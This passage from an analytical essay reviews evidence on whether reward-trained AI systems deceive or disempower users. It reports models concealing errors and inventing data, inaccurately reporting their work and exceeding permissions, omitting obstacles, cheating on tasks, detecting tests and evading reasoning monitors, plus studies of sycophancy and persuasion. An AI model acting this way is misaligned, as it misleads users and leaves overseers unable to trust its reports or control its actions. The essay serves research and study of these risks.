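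A rise of 188.6% means disinformation almost tripled, but it could have gone from one post in a hundred to three or from twenty to fifty-eight. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false. The audiences were also simulated, so the models may have learned what persuades another language model.

Still, the gains were modest, and falsehood rose by more in every case. This fits the pessimists' claim that a small advantage is enough to determine what a maximiser does. It also shows that the problem would remain even if the score perfectly measured what the user wants. A seller wants more sales, and a model trained on a more accurate measure of sales would only learn more precisely which exaggerations work.

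### How newer models report their own work

By 2026 developers were training models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and people increasingly depended on a model's report of its work. This is the booking problem on a larger scale, because the user sees the report but few of the steps behind it.

Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that during development, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden notes with reminders to conceal errors from users and, in some of the notes, to invent missing data. This goes further than a misleading sentence because the model set up the concealment before replying. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the six cases as an initial set. They do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

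In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than the model before it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that in some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond what it had permission to do. *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (Mint, 2026) adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour may well have a common cause, because a score that rewards finished work penalises a model for stopping to say that it is stuck.

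GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, substantially reduced these omissions.

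If a model writes a confident summary that doesn't mention a missing file, the user will probably believe, wrongly, that the work is complete. The omission meets the definition of deception only if training favoured it because reports without bad news scored higher. The tests don't establish that, and a model might also leave things out because its makers wanted shorter answers.

Good results on such tests have also become harder to interpret. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the new models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well mainly when it detects a test resembles the small Llama model that behaved well with everyone except the vulnerable 2%.

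### Cheating on tasks

Outside organisations now measure a related habit, cheating on the task itself, for example by finding a hidden answer key or making an automatic check pass without doing the work. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

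An agent that had 500 such opportunities in a week would cheat about 4 times at the lowest rate and 314 times at the highest. Gray Swan thinks even the lowest rate could lead to frequent dishonesty, since agents get many chances a day.

These rates measure how often models cheat on tasks, not how often they deceive users. An agent that copies an answer from a key has fooled a checking program, but it might tell the user exactly what it did if asked. Gray Swan tests for manipulative design separately, in one of the tracker's 17 tests. The cheating rates matter here because they show whether models exploit flaws in whatever scores them. Gray Swan believes models often learn to do this in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check and find a way to pass it without doing the task.

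The figures also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) describes CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on it at 11%, compared with 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok. Anthropic's models cheated much less than Grok on both tests, but a user couldn't take either test's figures as the chance that a model will cheat on their own work.

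A flawed score does not always teach a model to cheat. The research group EleutherAI trained models on programming tasks with a checker that had a loophole, and compared the results with those from a secure checker. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the models learned to use the loophole very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for one. Models in the booking experiment probably learned to cheat more readily because their cheat was easier to find by chance. A false confirmation takes one sentence, but exploiting a checking program may take several unusual steps, and a model gets no reward until it completes them all.

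### How far these results extend

Optimists now have much less reason to doubt that training would discover short lies. Models have quickly learned to tell them when rewarded for users' ratings, evaluators' approval, sales, votes and engagement. Optimists still have reason to doubt that training would discover long campaigns, because none of these studies showed a model learning a plan that unfolds over months, such as gradually lowering somebody's ambitions. Better training methods over longer horizons could change that.

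The experiments can't show how often deception would occur in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues chose conversations in which they expected it, and El and Zou chose competitions that reward persuasion. Training on a score that falsehood can't easily raise, such as whether a proof passes a reliable checker, would give a very different result. But given the 2% finding, a system used by a hundred million people could behave perfectly in almost every conversation and still exploit two million users.

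It is also unclear whether the models pursue whatever their grader rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking, or have only acquired habits that earned approval, as Turner would expect. The therapy model may have learned to seek approval by whatever means work, or only to encourage people who sound dependent. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour spread to topics the models hadn't trained on, and often to other kinds of conversation. That rules out a narrow habit, but a broad habit of telling people what they want to hear and a pursuit of approval would explain it equally well.

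Cheating rates in the trackers range from 0.8% to 62.8%, which counts against the strongest pessimistic claim, that every system trained to score highly ends up gaming its score. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over this behaviour through what they reward and penalise. Yet the model with the lowest cheating rate also left obstacles out of its reports more often, so reducing one kind of dishonesty does not guarantee a reduction in another.

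There is much less evidence about inquiry and work. The nudge against booking shows that training can teach a system to discourage an activity that brings it bad ratings, but planning a holiday is not much like inquiry or work. None of these experiments tested whether training on people's approval leads a system to do a task for someone rather than teach them to do it.

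## What happens to people who use agreeable or effort-saving AI

A flattering model does little harm if its users dislike flattery or ignore it. The pessimists' case depends on people rewarding a system that misleads them or draws them away from inquiry and work, and changing as a result. Studies of how people respond to such systems have mostly instructed ordinary chatbots to flatter or persuade, and hardly any have used a system trained to maximise its users' reward. They therefore show how much reward such a system could gain by misleading people and how much it could influence them, but not how it would behave.

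### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 chatbots approve of what their users have done. The chatbots approved 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the chatbots took the writer's side 51% of the time.

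The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

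People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants trusted it more, but flattery influenced them about as much as it did those who knew the reply came from a machine.

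The chatbot in the live chats was GPT-4o, which had been instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified but had not been trained to please these participants (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint). It approved of users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so people already encounter this level of flattery. The participants' ratings show what training on approval would reinforce.

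The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The other version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so much of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. There is some evidence for this from politics, where *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots instructed to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while chatbots instructed to strengthen those views did not make them more confident. But people may hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about a recent row with a flatmate. Even if flattery adds nothing to people's confidence, someone who takes a quarrel to a chatbot instead of a frank friend misses the criticism that would have led to an apology.

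The hopeful view counts friendship among the main sources of human reward. Losing a friend would reduce someone's reward for a long time, so a system that added up that reward over many years would have a reason to recommend the apology, while a system scored on ratings at the end of the chat has a reason to discourage it.

### How users rate conversations that mislead them

The chats in these experiments lasted minutes, and the participants were paid to take part. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. A Claude model classified each conversation by its "disempowerment potential", the researchers' term for whether it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their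 values.

Claude is closer to a reward-maximising system than the instructed chatbots are, but companies train assistants only partly on what people prefer. They also use other material, such as examples that follow written principles.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software.

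Claude seldom invented things in these conversations. Much more often, it agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, for example that colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Users usually asked for this agreement and then built on it. When people come looking for confirmation, a system that maximises ratings only has to supply it, whereas pessimists usually imagine the system leading and the person following.

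Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those where the user had visibly come to believe something false. Conversations where users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret, received a share well below average.

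| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Potential to mislead the user or take over their judgement | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had judged or acted against their own values | Well below average |

People rate an AI's response badly when they notice that it harmed them, but well when they don't notice. A woman who sends her former partner a message that Claude wrote, and regrets it at once, can give a thumbs down, but a man who now believes that his neighbours are spying on him thinks he has learned something important. The hindsight method, which asks people for their judgement later, would therefore help her more than him.

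These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Conversations about personal life might get more thumbs up than conversations about broken software, regardless of what Claude says, though Sharma and colleagues report a similar pattern within each subject.

The researchers also tested how Anthropic's training would handle such preferences. They used a preference model, which predicts people's approval during training and which Anthropic had built to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected replies using the preference model. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. A score based only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down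 ratings would probably have favoured the disempowering ones. This supports the view that the outcome depends on how replies are scored, but a score that is neutral about misleading people does not prevent it.

Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

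### Letting a machine do the cheating

People dislike thinking of themselves as cheats, which discourages them from deceiving others through an assistant. Thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that this deterrent is weaker when people hand the task to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises the results in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

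Participants watched a die roll and received more money for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5, and the maximum is 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how explicitly those participants had to instruct it.

| How the participant reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
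| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose whether to train the machine on an honest, a partly honest or a dishonest player's reports | About half |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

Honesty fell as the instruction became vaguer. Participants who used the dial didn't have to write down a false number or even ask for one, and between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could.

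The researchers also asked people to write instructions in their own words, and gave these to language models and to human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases in the die game and humans in 42%. In a game about reporting income for tax, GPT-4 complied in 61% of cases and humans in 26%. Several other models gave similar results.

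None of these machines had been trained to maximise the participants' reward, and none of them persuaded anyone to cheat. But with the dial, as with a reward-maximising system, the person names an outcome and leaves the method to the machine. The restaurant owner might never ask for fake reviews, but she might well ask for more customers. A system that maximised her reward would have a reason to keep her instructions that vague, because she would get the money without feeling like a cheat. It wouldn't have to lie to her, because she would rather not ask how it brought the customers in.

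The stakes in these games were small, and participants may have taken a dial with "maximize profit" at one end as a sign that profit was a legitimate choice. The results may therefore exaggerate how readily people would defraud a victim they could picture.

The researchers tried several ways to stop the language models from cheating. An explicit ban on cheating in the specific task, written into the user's instructions, worked best. General appeals to ethics were less effective. A person who hopes to profit from the cheating is unlikely to add the ban, so the designer, who can't foresee every task, would have to provide the protection.

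### Handing over decisions

Sharma and colleagues also give some idea of what happens when people use AI to save effort. In one common pattern, complete scripting, users asked what to say to a partner, an employer or a court, accepted the text word for word, and returned for the next line. Some said they could no longer think for themselves, or asked Claude to think for them. In the most dependent conversations, which ran to hundreds of exchanges, people asked whether to shower or eat first.

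These users got what they asked for, and nobody deceived them. A system scored on satisfaction would not score higher by offering less. The script gives the user a good message right away, while helping them find their own words takes longer and may produce a worse one.

The study probably misses much of the loss that an objective-list theorist would care about. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill isn't in itself disempowering, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Their figures therefore leave out a programmer who lets Claude write code that he once enjoyed writing and who endorses the arrangement. Software made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates. This is reassuring about accurate beliefs and people acting on their own values, but it is almost no evidence about skill and achievement.

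The data can't show whether reliance on Claude caused anyone to lose an ability, because the researchers saw each conversation separately. A dependent user may also have struggled with decisions before chatbots existed. To find out whether reliance was the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without the assistant, then compare what both groups can do without it.

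Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the case of loneliness. Some users treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner, and some told it that they had nobody else. Among the conversations that showed dependence, about a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed. Isolation may lead people to a chatbot, or the chatbot may make it easier to neglect friends, and both may be true of the same person. Either way, if lonely people talk to a reward-maximising AI longer and rate it higher, it gains nothing by helping them make friends.

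Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a teacher in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around an AI that had changed people's minds more effectively than the debaters had. The debaters could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by one point on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. They were already among the best in the world, so beginners might gain more.

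### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an AI system could change what people believe. They ran about 16,000 text conversations. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's view on a question of British policy, and the rest were neutral chats for comparison. The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points out of 100, compared with about 8 for the debaters. Among people who began by opposing the view, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking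 to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The researchers instructed commercial models to persuade by supplying information, so these systems weren't maximising the listener's reward. Their advantage came from the volume of text they produced. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

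Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when the other side was making things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. A system scored on how much people feel they are learning could therefore raise its score with falsehoods, and people could not tell from their own sense of progress. The hopeful view needs a score that tracks whether a person's predictions improve, which is much harder to measure than the feeling of learning.

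The same power can correct mistakes. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by nearly 12 points when the AI supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade, and by about as much when it treated the conversation as a debate. It fell much less when the AI had to persuade without evidence. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to Bob, and it needed no flattery. An AI scored on Bob's satisfaction would have less incentive to correct him, because people who hold such beliefs may prefer a chatbot that shares them.

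*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model that merely discussed a political issue had no detectable effect on people's positions, whatever its own leanings, while a model instructed to argue for a side had a large and statistically significant effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In the trackers of cheating, however, Claude cheated far less than Grok, so a model's persuasiveness is a poor guide to how honestly it behaves.

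People can also resist an AI's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and people argued back more. Suspicion that makes people harder to mislead can also make them harder to correct, as it did here.

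### Whether the influence lasts

The theorem about influence assumes that a person who has changed stays changed, but in these experiments much of the change faded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month among voters in Britain, and a third among voters in the United States. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

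The decline seems to slow down, however. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01

Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% at five months or later. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest a small part of the change lasts. An assistant talks to its user every day, whereas a canvasser visits once, so small lasting changes could add up over hundreds of conversations.

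Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close to testing this. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved them by 21.

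The open conversation confirms that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to a conversation meant to persuade them, as Hackenburg and colleagues had paid their participants to do. The two studies measured opinion differently, so their figures of 21 and 13 points aren't directly comparable. The gap between 1 and 21 points within a single experiment is more informative. Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) had likewise argued a few days earlier, in the essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that there was no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments.

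This is good evidence that an assistant could not easily reshape its users' convictions without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about a system that maximises reward. The chatbot's task was to argue against what people believed, whether or not they liked its replies, and it could do so only when they raised the subject. A system that maximised ratings would rarely do this, because users would not welcome it. It would get higher ratings by agreeing with the man who suspects his neighbours, or by writing the message that saves someone an awkward evening, and in the Claude conversations people asked for these things themselves.

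A small average change can also come from a few people changing a great deal. If 2% of users moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, the average change would be 1 point. The small Llama model trained on approval learned to treat its most susceptible 2% of users differently, whereas the covert chatbot used the same approach with everybody. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant. Views on economic policy may be easier or harder to change than a wish to finish a thesis.
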